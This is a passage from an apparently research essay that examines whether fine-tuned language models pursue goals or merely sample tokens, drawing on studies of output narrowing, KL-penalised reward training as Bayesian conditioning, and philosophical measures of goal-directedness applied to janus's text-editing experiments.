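where H is the entropy of the tuned model's distribution. The penalty is then exactly the entropy that the tuned model has lost. With 101 numbers, always writing 97 costs 4.6, and writing it half the time with the rest spread evenly costs 1.6. If raters like every number equally, the reward gives nothing in return for that cost, so training should leave the even spread alone.

By the same reasoning, reinforcement learning could narrow output wherever raters have a preference. Poetry may be an example, since a commenter on the post found that text-davinci-003 kept writing rhymes when told not to, while text-davinci-002 could switch forms easily. The post acknowledges that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed a loss of calibration after reinforcement learning. It claims only that nobody has given a strong reason to expect more collapse from reinforcement learning than from supervised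 fine-tuning.

The post also questions whether text-davinci-002 inherited its collapse from the outputs of models trained with reinforcement learning, since text-davinci-003 did not collapse. This inference is weak because text-davinci-003 came out later and cannot have supplied those outputs.

The same commenter's more basic objection was that next-token entropy can miss the sameness people notice. A grandmaster playing a weak opponent may have many good moves at every turn, all leading to a win. Stories that always end at a wedding could likewise vary freely from word to word. One of the post's authors replied that they had tried comparing whole completions by meaning, but the method had rated similar completions as far apart.

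### The branching factor

Yang and colleagues carried out a broader study of the narrowing at the level of tokens. The effective number of choices they measured has a precise definition. For an answer of N tokens to a prompt x, the branching factor is

B = exp( H(Y₁, …, Y_N | x) / N )

where H is the entropy of the whole answer, so H / N is the average entropy per token. A text that forks into two equal options at each of ten steps has 1,024 possible versions and a branching factor of 2.

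The average branching factor can be the same for models that make their choices at different points in the text. Yang and colleagues describe two models that write two-token texts. One chooses evenly between two tokens at each step. The other chooses evenly among four tokens at the first step, after which the second token is certain. Each can write four equally likely texts, so both have a branching factor of 2, but only the second model has settled its whole text after one token. Yang and colleagues therefore also tracked the branching factor by position, in blocks of five tokens.

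The researchers drew 50 answers per prompt, mostly from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories. At the start of answers, alignment could cut the branching factor, the effective number of options for each token, from about 12 to 1.2. If those rates held for 20 tokens, the first would allow about 4 × 10²¹ effective texts and the second about 38. Alignment affected the branching factor far more than the model's size, its generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

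When so few next tokens are likely, changing the sampling settings has little effect. When Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and removed the limit on unlikely tokens, the aligned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 lost 3 per cent of its score on science questions, while its base model lost 19 per cent. This helps explain why a temperature of 1.4 had so little effect when janus tried it. Alignment gave less protection at 8 billion parameters, where the aligned model lost 20 per cent and the base model 31 per cent.

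The team also used story-writing prompts to measure how much each stage of training narrows the distribution. In one publicly released series of models, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. It then fell to 2.17 after further training with either reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. A version of DPO that kept collecting new preferences avoided some of this extra narrowing. In the OLMo 2 family, supervised fine-tuning caused a drop of 42 per cent at 7 billion parameters, and DPO a drop of 21 per cent. At 13 billion, DPO had the larger effect, with a drop of 26 per cent compared with 15 per cent for supervised fine-tuning.

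These figures are evidence against treating a narrow distribution as a sign of training on rewards. In two of the three cases, most of the narrowing came from next-token prediction on chosen examples. That training does not reward steering, so a low branching factor is weak evidence that a model has learned to steer.

### A few words from an assistant

Yang and colleagues suspect that alignment adds little new to a base model. They hypothesize that the base model already contains low-entropy paths, and that alignment makes it start with phrases such as "Sure" that lead onto those paths.

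To test this, the researchers had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model write answers. Whenever the probability of its top token was low, the small aligned Llama 3 supplied one word, and then the base model continued. Most of these interventions came near the start. The branching factor of the base model's text dropped quickly on general instructions and more slowly, though still substantially, on exam questions. Because the aligned model was much smaller, the researchers attribute the drop to the style of its words rather than greater ability.

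The result makes it plausible that a short opening causes much of the narrowing. It also fits the answer about bugs, where both edits that janus described in detail left the evasive opening in place. However, the aligned model intervened exactly where the base model was uncertain, so some of the drop in branching factor could come from removing those forks. A cleaner test would give the base model a fixed opening and then let it continue without intervention. A low branching factor also does not show that the base model reached the same conclusions as an aligned one.

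Random numbers are also a problem for this hypothesis. One of janus's prompts ended with "Ok, the integer is", which gave both models the assistant's opening, yet only text-davinci-002 spiked at 97. In that case, fine-tuning must have changed the distribution after the opening, not just the chance of writing the opening. Selecting existing paths may describe most of alignment's effect on long answers, but it doesn't describe all of it.

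### A block of noise

The branching factor usually falls as an answer gets longer, which might look like the model approaching an ending it has already chosen. To test whether the fall depends on alignment, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's output with random tokens, let the model continue, and compared the branching factor with that of an ordinary answer at the same position.

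The branching factor jumped after the random block, then generally fell again as the model kept writing. This happened in both base and aligned models, but the aligned models' branching factor stayed much lower and fell again faster. One aligned model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had such a low branching factor throughout that noise may have distorted its curve. The team concluded that text generation tends to narrow as the model conditions on its own words, and that alignment determines how low the branching factor goes and how quickly.

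Renewed confidence after a disturbance is therefore not evidence of a goal, since base models show it even after random text. The experiment is weaker evidence of why confidence returns. The random block was meaningless and also wasn't written by the model, and only a test with a coherent passage by another writer could separate the effects of these two differences. The branching factor also doesn't measure what a model becomes confident about, and text-davinci-002 was confident in a different answer after the edit that finally broke janus's pattern.

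In a related test, the team gave models a task and a partly completed plan, followed by a message from the environment. A warehouse robot, for example, might learn that its corridor was clear or that a cart was blocking it. Bad news and random characters both raised the branching factor compared with news that the plan was working. The effect was largest in less aligned models and sometimes close to zero in the most heavily aligned ones. A model that ignored the cart and a model that immediately found another route could both show no increase, so this measurement cannot distinguish an insensitive sampler from a capable planner.

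Yang and colleagues do describe models as committing to a path. They cut off answers from a small reasoning model after 25 or 200 tokens, sampled new continuations, and reported that accuracy fell, more sharply after the later cut. But sampling alone should not cause such a fall. If a prefix comes from the model's own distribution and the continuation does too, the combined text has exactly the same distribution as an uninterrupted answer:

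p(prefix | x) · p(continuation | x, prefix) = p(answer | x)

Average accuracy should therefore stay the same. The drop must come from some other difference, perhaps in how the team chose the prefixes or pooled the samples. Until that difference is clear, the drop is poor evidence of commitment.

### Different words for the same idea

The branching factor counts two phrasings of one thought as two options, so it cannot be used to answer the objection about chess and weddings. That requires comparing whole answers by meaning. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Artificial Hivemind* for more than 70 language models, 25 of which they report in detail. They drew 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. They used another model to convert every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the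 cosine similarity between embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way.

In 79 per cent of model-request pairs, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Alibaba models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the answers compared it to a river.

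Agreement between models fits the sampler view fairly well, since models that learned from similar text should assign high probability to similar answers. It would also arise if several companies trained their models to satisfy similar raters. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the cause is pretraining data, alignment or contamination of one model's training data by another's output.

The similarity scores also need a fair baseline. Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers from their whole collection score between 0.1 and 0.2, but only as a guide to the scale, since most such pairs answer different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to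 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61 per cent of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even under a sampling method meant to increase variety. Real repetition remains after this correction, but much of the raw score comes from answering the same request in a similar style.

Schaeffer and colleagues also collected new answers from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A model's answers to the same request for a metaphor had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with the earlier study. A language model then labelled the images in 750 metaphors about time. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them, and the next most common image, a sculptor, in 18.4 per cent. (Some answers offered several metaphors.) But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and people have long compared it to a river. Nobody has measured how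 often people would choose the river if asked the same question. The team ran a small pilot with crowdsourced answers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the request, including one that cast the model as a poet known for startling images and another that told it to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. All five increased the spread of the embeddings on most measures. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea for a topic fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of the answers that the labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which was not statistically significant, and more answers became impossible to classify. The less common answers therefore remained in the models' distributions, as the sampler view predicts. But an assistant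 that aims to give users what they ask for would also write a different metaphor when asked for one.

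## Why an optimal goal-seeker can also be written as a next-token sampler

For one common kind of training, the agent view and the sampler view describe the same thing. When developers reward a model's answers and add a KL penalty, the optimal policy is the original model with its probabilities reweighted, so it is both a goal-seeker and a next-token sampler.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

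Without the KL penalty, the best policy writes only the top-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

With the penalty, training tries to maximise

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − b Σ p(y) log [ p(y) / p₀(y) ]

where p is the model in training, p₀ is the original model, r(y) is the reward for a complete answer y, and b is the weight of the penalty. The second sum is the KL divergence of p from p₀. The prompt stays fixed, so the formulas leave it out.

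The solution is

p\*(y) = p₀(y) exp( r(y) / b ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = b log [ p\*(y) / p₀(y) ] + b log Z. Putting this in place of r(y) in the objective makes p₀ cancel, leaving

J(p) = b log Z − b Σ p(y) log [ p(y) / p\*(y) ]

The first term is the same for every p. The sum is the KL divergence of p from p\*, which is never negative and is zero only when p equals p\*, so p\* is the only optimal policy.

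The penalty therefore makes the optimal model spread its probability across answers instead of always writing the highest-scoring one. Suppose again that "Probably" scores 0.90 and "Most likely" scores 0.89, and that the original model is equally likely to write either. With b at 0.1, the tilted model p\* writes "Probably" 52 per cent of the time and "Most likely" 48 per cent. Lowering b to 0.001 raises the share for "Probably" to more than 99.99 per cent. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, a shrinking b concentrates the distribution on the highest-scoring answers among those the original model could give. An answer with an original probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

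Korbak and colleagues show that one can fold the penalty into the reward, so that the total reward for an answer y is r(y) + b log [ p₀(y) / p(y) ]. This goal is unusual because an answer is worth less the more often the model writes it, whereas a win in chess is worth the same however often the player wins. At the optimum, the total reward is b log Z for every answer, including those the model hardly ever writes.

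### The reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues also read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and exp( r(y) / b ) as the evidence. This reading requires rewards of zero or less, because a probability cannot exceed one. Subtracting the highest reward from all of them meets this requirement and changes only Z.

Sampling from the tilted model is equivalent to sampling from the original model and keeping only answers that a judge approves, where the judge approves each answer at random with a probability that depends on its reward. Suppose answers that end in A have a reward of 1, the others have a reward of 0, and b is 0.25. Subtracting the maximum reward from both gives 0 and −1, so the judge approves every answer that ends in A and approves each of the others with probability exp(−1/0.25) = exp(−4), or 1.8 per cent.

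Sampling from the original model until this judge approves an answer would produce the same distribution without any training. Korbak and colleagues mention this method, called rejection sampling, as another way to approach such a target. One could also fine-tune the original model on the approved answers by ordinary next-token prediction, and p\* would again have the lowest possible loss. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 in roughly this way.

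At the optimum, RLHF with a KL penalty is a form of conditioning, and b determines how strongly it favors high-reward outputs. This weakens the contrast between RLHF and conditioning in *Take 13 RLHF bad conditioning good*.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning. They argue that reinforcement learning without the penalty makes text degenerate, while some methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. Matching the target therefore seems to explain the success. This is a good argument about what keeps text fluent and varied, but it is weaker against the agent view because the target is itself built from a reward. A model that matches the target earns the best possible penalised reward, whether or not its developers call the training reinforcement learning.

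### The value of a token

A language model has to choose tokens, and the reward arrives only when the answer is complete. To find the right probability for a token, one adds up the weights of all the answers that begin with the text so far plus that token. If s is the text so far and c stands for a possible completion, define

V(s) = b log Σ p₀(c | s) exp( r(s + c) / b )

The tilted model then gives the next token a the probability

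p\*(a | s) = p₀(a | s) · exp( [ V(s + a) − V(s) ] / b )

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives this relation for language models. Reinforcement learning researchers call V a soft value function. It lies between the average and the highest possible reward of the original model's completions, and moves towards the highest as b shrinks.

Suppose the original model is equally likely to start an answer with either of two openings. It goes on to ending A with probability 0.6 after the first opening and 0.2 after the second. With the same rewards and b as before, the openings have values of 0.88 and 0.62. The tilted model, still drawing one token at a time, chooses the first opening 74 per cent of the time because it is more likely to lead to A, although neither opening earns any reward itself.

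The same arithmetic reproduces the strangest part of the wedding anecdote. Suppose a wedding earns a reward of 1, any other ending earns 0, and b is 0.1. The original model inserts a section break 1 per cent of the time. A fresh story after the break reaches a wedding 5 per cent of the time, but the current story would reach one only 0.01 per cent of the time. The tilted model then inserts the break 78 per cent of the time. If the current story could also reach a wedding 5 per cent of the time, the tilted model would insert the break only 1 per cent of the time, like the original. janus's prediction about section breaks therefore also follows from the sampler description.

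We also can't tell from a model's outputs whether the reward was attached to the ending. Rafailov and colleagues build on an older theorem about different rewards that lead to the same optimal policy. In the example, we could remove the reward for A and instead give a reward of 0.10 for the first opening and −0.16 for the second, with similar rewards for later tokens. An agent that considers only the reward for its current token would then make exactly the same choices as the agent that considers the reward for the ending.

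### Scoring whole answers and scoring tokens

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) generalize this connection in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*. An energy-based model gives each complete answer a score R(y) and a probability proportional to exp(R(y)). The name comes from physics, where states with lower energy are more probable. The model scores only complete answers, so its probabilities take the ending into account. The tilted model is an energy-based model with the score R(y) = r(y) / b + log p₀(y).

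Blondel and colleagues prove that energy-based models and next-token models correspond one to one. If g(s, a) is the part of the whole-answer score that token a contributes, the matching next-token score is

q(s, a) = g(s, a) + log Σ exp q(s + a, a′)

where the sum runs over every token a′ that could come next. A token that ends the answer has only the first term. One works backwards from the ends of all possible answers, and each step carries information about the future into an earlier score.

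Converting a next-token model into an energy-based one takes little compute, because it only requires subtracting the second term. The opposite conversion is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ answers of 20 tokens. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) therefore treats a next-token model as an exact sampling procedure in which learned estimates replace these sums.

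The correct probability of a token already depends on everything that could follow it, so predicting only the next token doesn't prevent a model from taking its ending into account. In a plain-language summary of *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, the researchers write that a perfect predictor is "acting as if it had planned out its entire response in advance". The proof concerns the probabilities and not how a network arrives at them, so it doesn't show that a network actually plans ahead.

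Rafailov and colleagues conclude that any language model is optimal for some reward. That includes base models and even a program that flips a fair coin, which is optimal if heads and tails receive the same reward. Calling a model an optimal goal-seeker therefore rules out as little as calling it a next-token predictor. The claim becomes informative only if someone specifies the reward beforehand or finds one much simpler than a list of the model's outputs. The reward guaranteed by Rafailov and colleagues' argument may be erratic.

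Sharpening can also count as pursuing a goal. A reward of 3b log p₀(y), which favours text that was likely under the original model, raises p₀ to the fourth power. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) uses this to treat sharpening and training on a task reward as different settings of the same objective.

Blondel and colleagues also answer Bachmann and Nagarajan, whose models failed to find the right path through a simple graph. A model with perfect look-ahead would achieve the lowest possible loss under teacher forcing, so Blondel and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of reaching that minimum. Both findings can be true because a perfect predictor would choose the right first step, but the networks Bachmann and Nagarajan trained did not become perfect predictors.

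Blondel and colleagues checked the theory by training tiny models on artificial data, with so few possible answers that a computer could sum over all of them. A whole-answer model and a next-token model reached the same loss, and their losses stayed close throughout training. This confirms the mathematics when the networks can fit the data almost perfectly, a condition that large models may not meet.

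### A nudge in numbers

An experimenter can also nudge the model by replacing the first opening, once the model has written it, with the second. This lowers the original model's probability of ending in A from 0.6 to 0.2. The table compares the tilted model with one that only sharpens the original distribution, by raising the probability of each ending to the fourth power and rescaling.

| Model | A before the nudge | A after the nudge | Odds of A before | Odds of A after |
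|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Tilted | 0.99 | 0.93 | 82 | 14 |
| Sharpened | 0.84 | 0.004 | 5.1 | 0.004 |

The tilted model returns to A, but the sharpened model does not. A return after this kind of nudge is therefore evidence against pure sharpening, the account in which alignment only scales up the model's scores. This holds only if the nudge makes A less likely than the alternative in the original model. If A is still more likely, sharpening also produces a return, as in the earlier example of the evasive ending. Experimenters need to check this by running the original model on the edited text.

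The nudge divides the odds of A by 6 in both the original and the tilted model, so the tilted model does not resist the disturbance any more strongly. It still ends in A because the reward had already multiplied the odds of A by 55, which more than offsets the nudge. A nudge that lowered the original model's probability of A below 1.8 per cent would leave the tilted model more likely to write the alternative. An optimal goal-seeker of this kind can therefore fail to return to A after a strong nudge.

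A sampler with a shifted prior gives the same figures. Suppose fine-tuning has multiplied the odds of a world where answers end in A by 55, and the second opening is evidence against that world by a factor of 6. Bayes' rule then gives odds of 82 before the nudge and 14 after it. We could not distinguish this sampler from a model that maximises the penalised reward, however many samples we drew from these two contexts, because both have the same distribution in each context.

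### Where a trained model can differ

Very different processes can produce the same distribution. After the nudge, the rejection sampler would also end in A 93 per cent of the time. It would generate an average of 4.7 drafts for each one it kept, compared with 1.6 before the nudge, and the original model would generate those drafts without any information about the reward. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) describes a method that looks ahead using functions separate from the model. These functions estimate the future value of a partial text and guide the sampling. A trained network has to produce its scores for each token in a single pass. It might do this by representing the ending, or it might have learned which openings tend to earn rewards without representing any particular ending.

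It will also get the value term somewhat wrong. Blondel and colleagues note that the network must estimate the value of all possible continuations from only the text so far. They prove that if every next-token score is within ε of the correct one, the KL divergence from the ideal distribution is at most 2Tε for answers of up to T tokens. For 300 tokens and an error of 0.01, that limit is 6. Always writing 97 diverges from an even spread by only 4.6, so even a model that collapsed this way could be within the limit. Real errors may do far less damage than the upper limit allows, but the theorem offers little reassurance about long answers.

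Experiments suggest that the approximation can be poor where planning matters. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) trained models to pause at some positions and feed their internal states back into themselves for several steps before choosing a token. During training, these steps had to predict the next several tokens. The models did substantially better than ordinary next-token models at mazes, Sudoku and a set of reasoning problems called ProsQA. Some of the gain may come from the extra computation, but a network that computed the value term perfectly would not have improved.

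Training can also stop short of the optimum in a way that favours collapse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the problem to the direction of the KL divergence that current methods minimise, which averages over the model's own answers. If p\* splits evenly between two phrasings and the model writes only one, the divergence is 0.69, equivalent to losing 0.17 points of reward when b is 0.25. An exact optimiser would avoid that loss, but a model that never writes the other phrasing never receives the reward that would restore it. A dominant ending may therefore reflect stalled training more than a strong reward.

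Some developers leave out the explicit penalty and stop training before the model has moved too far from the original. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping early. It also says that the exact Bayesian result probably does not hold for early stopping, and that such results are only suggestive of what happens in practice.

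The formula offers the least assurance about edited text. The KL divergence between two models is a sum over positions in the text, with each context weighted by how often the model in training reaches it. Suppose the model would write a strange sentence once in a million answers, and that after it the model ends in A 1 per cent of the time instead of the ideal 93 per cent. On average, this mistake lowers the reward by less than a millionth of a point. It would almost never occur in training, so training would do almost nothing to correct it. The network may still handle the sentence sensibly by generalising from more ordinary text, but that depends on what it has learned to compute. The formula therefore does not determine how a particular network arrives at its ending or what it does after a sentence it would never have written.

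## When returning after a disturbance is evidence of a goal

Only an experiment can show how a language model continues after a sentence it would never have written. If the model returns to its original ending, the cause could be a goal or a habit, and the experimenter needs a way to tell which. Philosophers faced this problem long before language models existed, when they tried to give one account of goal-directed behavior that covered a homing torpedo, a bacterium and a student walking to class.

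### Persistence, plasticity and the marble

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, trace the usual account of goal-directed behaviour to the philosophers Sommerhoff and Braithwaite in the early 1950s, and later to Ernest Nagel. On this account, goal-directed behaviour shows persistence and plasticity. Persistence means that a system returns to its course after a disturbance. A torpedo that follows the sound of a ship may veer towards a passing group of whales, but it turns back to the ship once the whales have gone. Plasticity means that the system can reach the same goal from different starting points or by different routes. The torpedo finds the ship whether the crew launches it from the south or the west.

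A marble in a bowl does both, since it rolls back if someone pushes it and reaches the bottom from any point on the side. Hardly anyone would say the marble has a goal, so critics complained that the definition was too broad.

Nagel replied that a goal-directed system has parts that respond to one another. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) gives his example of human blood, which the body keeps at about 90 per cent water. When the proportion drifts, organs such as the kidneys change what they do and bring it back. A marble has no such parts. Nagel also adopted Sommerhoff's requirement of orthogonality, which Okasha finds "somewhat obscure". It is meant to exclude anything that follows directly from a simple physical law. Roughly, the part that compensates must be able to vary independently of the thing it compensates for. A kidney could in principle remove water at any rate, whatever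 the state of the blood, so a change of rate in the right direction is informative. A marble does not meet this requirement, because the slope under it determines the force on it.

This reply answers the marble example but is less useful for language models. A large network has billions of parts that respond to one another, even when it is repeating a stock phrase. Its reaction to an edit could have been different, since the same architecture with other weights would react differently. A trained habit therefore meets both requirements. Nagel's idea of compensation is still useful. In a text, it would mean that later sentences make up for whatever the edit did to the argument.

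Other writers tried to distinguish goal-directed behaviour by its mechanism. In 1943 Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed that it depends on negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the system's course. The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected that people have searched for the Holy Grail, which cannot send signals to anyone. An ending that the model has not written yet cannot send signals either, so any feedback would have to come from something inside the network that represents the ending or estimates how likely it is.

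The biologist Ernst Mayr thought that a goal-directed process follows an internal program that encodes its endpoint, whereas natural laws alone govern the marble. Nagel objected that the knee reflex also follows a program. A language model's stock closing sentence could be a similar reflex. Nagel also objected that people recognise goals from behaviour, without seeing any program. Okasha answers that how we recognise a goal-directed process is a separate question from what makes it one. The two questions are closer for language models than they were for Nagel, because researchers can examine the network as well as its behaviour.

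A more recent proposal, Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, describes goals as temporary attractors in an organism's perception and movement. It also requires the organism to compensate for disturbances or try another strategy, and to finish in a meaningful way, for example by registering success or giving up coherently. On this account, whether an attractor is a goal depends on the behaviour around it.

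Lee and McShea measure persistence and plasticity as matters of degree rather than trying to define goal-directedness. They measure persistence by how much more likely than chance a system is to move towards the goal after a disturbance. They measure plasticity by how quickly the system's path lengthens as it starts farther from the goal, compared with how quickly a perfectly direct path would lengthen. They applied both measures to bacteria swimming towards food and to a person following a heat gradient. They warn that the measures can't be used to decide whether a system is goal-directed in the first place. A marble would presumably score well on both. The measures also require many paths, whereas janus's editing test produced one answer for each edit.

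### Predicting what the disturbance would do by itself

William Powers, an engineer who applied control theory to behaviour, proposed a test that rules out the marble without looking inside it. The experimenter guesses which variable a system controls, disturbs that variable, and works out how far it would move if nothing opposed the disturbance. If it moves much less than that, something is cancelling the disturbance. For example, a crosswind would push a car two metres sideways if nobody touched the wheel. If the car stays within a few centimetres of its line, the driver is probably controlling its position. The marble fails the test because its return is fully predictable from gravity and the shape of the bowl.

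For "Are bugs real?", the variable would be whether the answer leaves the reader to decide. janus disturbed the answer by editing it but did not predict what the edits alone would do. Running the base model on the edited text could have provided that prediction.

There is some reason to think the effect would have been small. The inserted sentence about shadows and substance only reported what some people might say, so it barely pushed the answer towards yes or no. Changing "there" to "bugs" in the opening sentence pushed it even less. When a disturbance has almost no effect, the system has almost nothing to cancel, so the return of the ending is weak evidence of a goal.

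How much of a disturbance a model appears to cancel also depends on the scale of measurement. In the earlier example of a model tilted towards rewarded endings, the nudge lowered the probability of the ending by 0.40 in the original model but by only 0.06 in the tilted one. The tilted model therefore cancelled about 85 per cent of the disturbance measured in probability, but none of it measured in odds. Because an optimal policy for a penalised reward can pass or fail Powers's test depending on the scale, an experimenter should choose the scale before seeing the results.

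### A wide basin and a small target

Some AI alignment researchers define an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of states, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. A marble in a bowl fits this definition, but balls bouncing around a billiard table do not, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate also fits, because it will still reach the same answer if someone overwrites the estimate while it is running.

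Under this definition, a marble and a person differ in how many kinds of disturbance they can overcome. A barrier across a valley stops a rolling marble, but a robot tasked with getting the marble to the bottom could lift it over. Systems also differ in how easily someone can give them a new target. A tiny change to the robot's memory can send it somewhere else, while no tiny change will make the marble settle halfway up the slope.

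*Defining optimization* notes that most attempts to define optimisation include simple attractors, although people care about optimisation because it is unusual or impressive. Its discussion also warns against choosing the target after seeing the outcome, since one can always claim that the system was optimising for whatever happened.

text-davinci-002 and the text it was extending do meet the definition, at least over a small region, though janus's edits tried only a few kinds of disturbance.

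The program that finds the square root replaces a bad estimate with a better one, but the model cannot delete a sentence that someone has inserted and has to write the rest of its answer with that sentence in place. The repeated closing line is therefore less informative than what the model writes between the edit and that line.

Asking text-davinci-002 for a clear and concise answer was enough to give it a new target. This is still weak evidence of a goal, because a jukebox also plays a different song when someone presses a different button. A better experiment would change the request and then disturb the answer by inserting an evasive sentence. If the model then returned to a straightforward reply, a single fixed template could not explain the return.

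### An agent or a device

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may treat a system as having beliefs and goals when this helps us to predict what it does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the idea into a calculation. A device description says directly which output follows each input. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

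P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed behaviour, averaged over all the goals on the list, and D is the same average for the device descriptions. Each average gives more weight to the descriptions that seemed more plausible beforehand.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices reacted only to the square in front and to the previous move. Each agent had one of the balloons as its goal. The table gives the negative logarithm of D and G for five of the paths, so a lower number means a better prediction.

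| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

For the magenta balloon, the difference gives odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but the agent description still did better because few other paths would have reached the balloon at all. When the triangle turns at the walls, the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts the same path as a goal of avoiding them.

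A system can count as an agent here without looking ahead. Orseau and colleagues mention one of the networks in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which plays well without searching through future moves. Describing the network as a device would take a long list of weights, but the description "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. A language model that computed each token without representing any ending could count as an agent in the same way.

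The model's answer about bugs can be described as the output of a device that follows a short rule. If an answer opens by saying that there is no one answer, the device closes it by leaving the matter to the individual. Alternatively, the model could be described as an agent whose goal is to avoid committing itself. If 20 different closing sentences would serve that goal equally well, the sentence that appeared has a probability of only 5 per cent under the agent description. If its probability is 90 per cent under the device description, each word-for-word return to it multiplies the odds in favour of the device by 18.

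The exact repetition that made janus's example striking is therefore better evidence for a template than for a goal of this kind. The reworded ending after the smaller edit fits such a goal more easily, but the model's conclusion after another edit that bugs are probably real is evidence against it. A few answers at temperature 0 aren't enough for a proper calculation, but they don't favour the agent explanation.

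The result of the calculation depends on which descriptions the observer includes. In another trial, the triangle set off for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. When Orseau and colleagues allowed an agent to change its goal occasionally, the agent description scored 30.3 and the device description scored 64.5, where lower is better. Without that allowance, the agent description scored 92.1, worse than the device description. Orseau and colleagues therefore call the probability subjective.

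In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine attempts to find goals in models' behaviour and internal states, and argue that neither approach can measure goal-directedness objectively. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether a language model has a goal in an absolute sense. It matters less to an experimenter who writes down two competing descriptions in advance and checks which one better predicts the answer after the next edit.

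### How well a goal predicts actions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also build on Dennett, but they compare a goal with pure chance instead of with a device. For a single choice among n actions, their score is

MEG = max over β of the average of [ log p_β(a) − log(1/n) ]

where a is the action that the system takes. The prediction p_β(a) is proportional to exp( β U(a) ), where U(a) is how well the action serves the goal and β is how reliably the system pursues it. Taking the best β means that a clumsy system can still score above zero. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

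In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction based on that goal has an average log probability of −0.50. Predicting by coin flip gives −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success.

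Goals that are easier to reach produce lower scores. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a grid with a cliff along one edge. When they enlarged the target from one square to four, the score of an optimal policy fell because more ways of moving would have reached the target. Similarly, once an answer has opened evasively, many possible continuations lead to an evasive ending.

Chance is a poor comparison for text, because tokens drawn with equal probability are gibberish and almost any fluent writing would look purposeful beside them. A more useful version of the score, which MacDermott and colleagues do not calculate, would replace 1/n with the base model's probabilities. Suppose an aligned model gives an evasive ending 93 per cent of the time after an edit. If the base model does so 20 per cent of the time on the same text, the score is 1.26. If the base model does so 85 per cent of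 the time, the score is 0.03. The aligned model behaves identically in both cases, but the evidence of a goal is about 40 times greater in the first. Without running the base model on the edited text, we can't tell which case janus's example resembles.

It is also hard to decide what to count as the goal. MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model against the text it writes would not be very insightful, because any deterministic policy looks perfectly directed at its own actions. The goal has to be something that the text affects, such as what a reader concludes about bugs. Two differently worded answers that leave the reader equally unsure would then count as equally successful. An experimenter could test whether the model changes its words after an edit to produce the same effect.

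The score also describes a system only in the situations it normally meets. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might distinguish a real goal from one that merely happens to fit, because a real goal should still predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Editing a model's answer is one such intervention.

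### Middle sentences that lead nowhere

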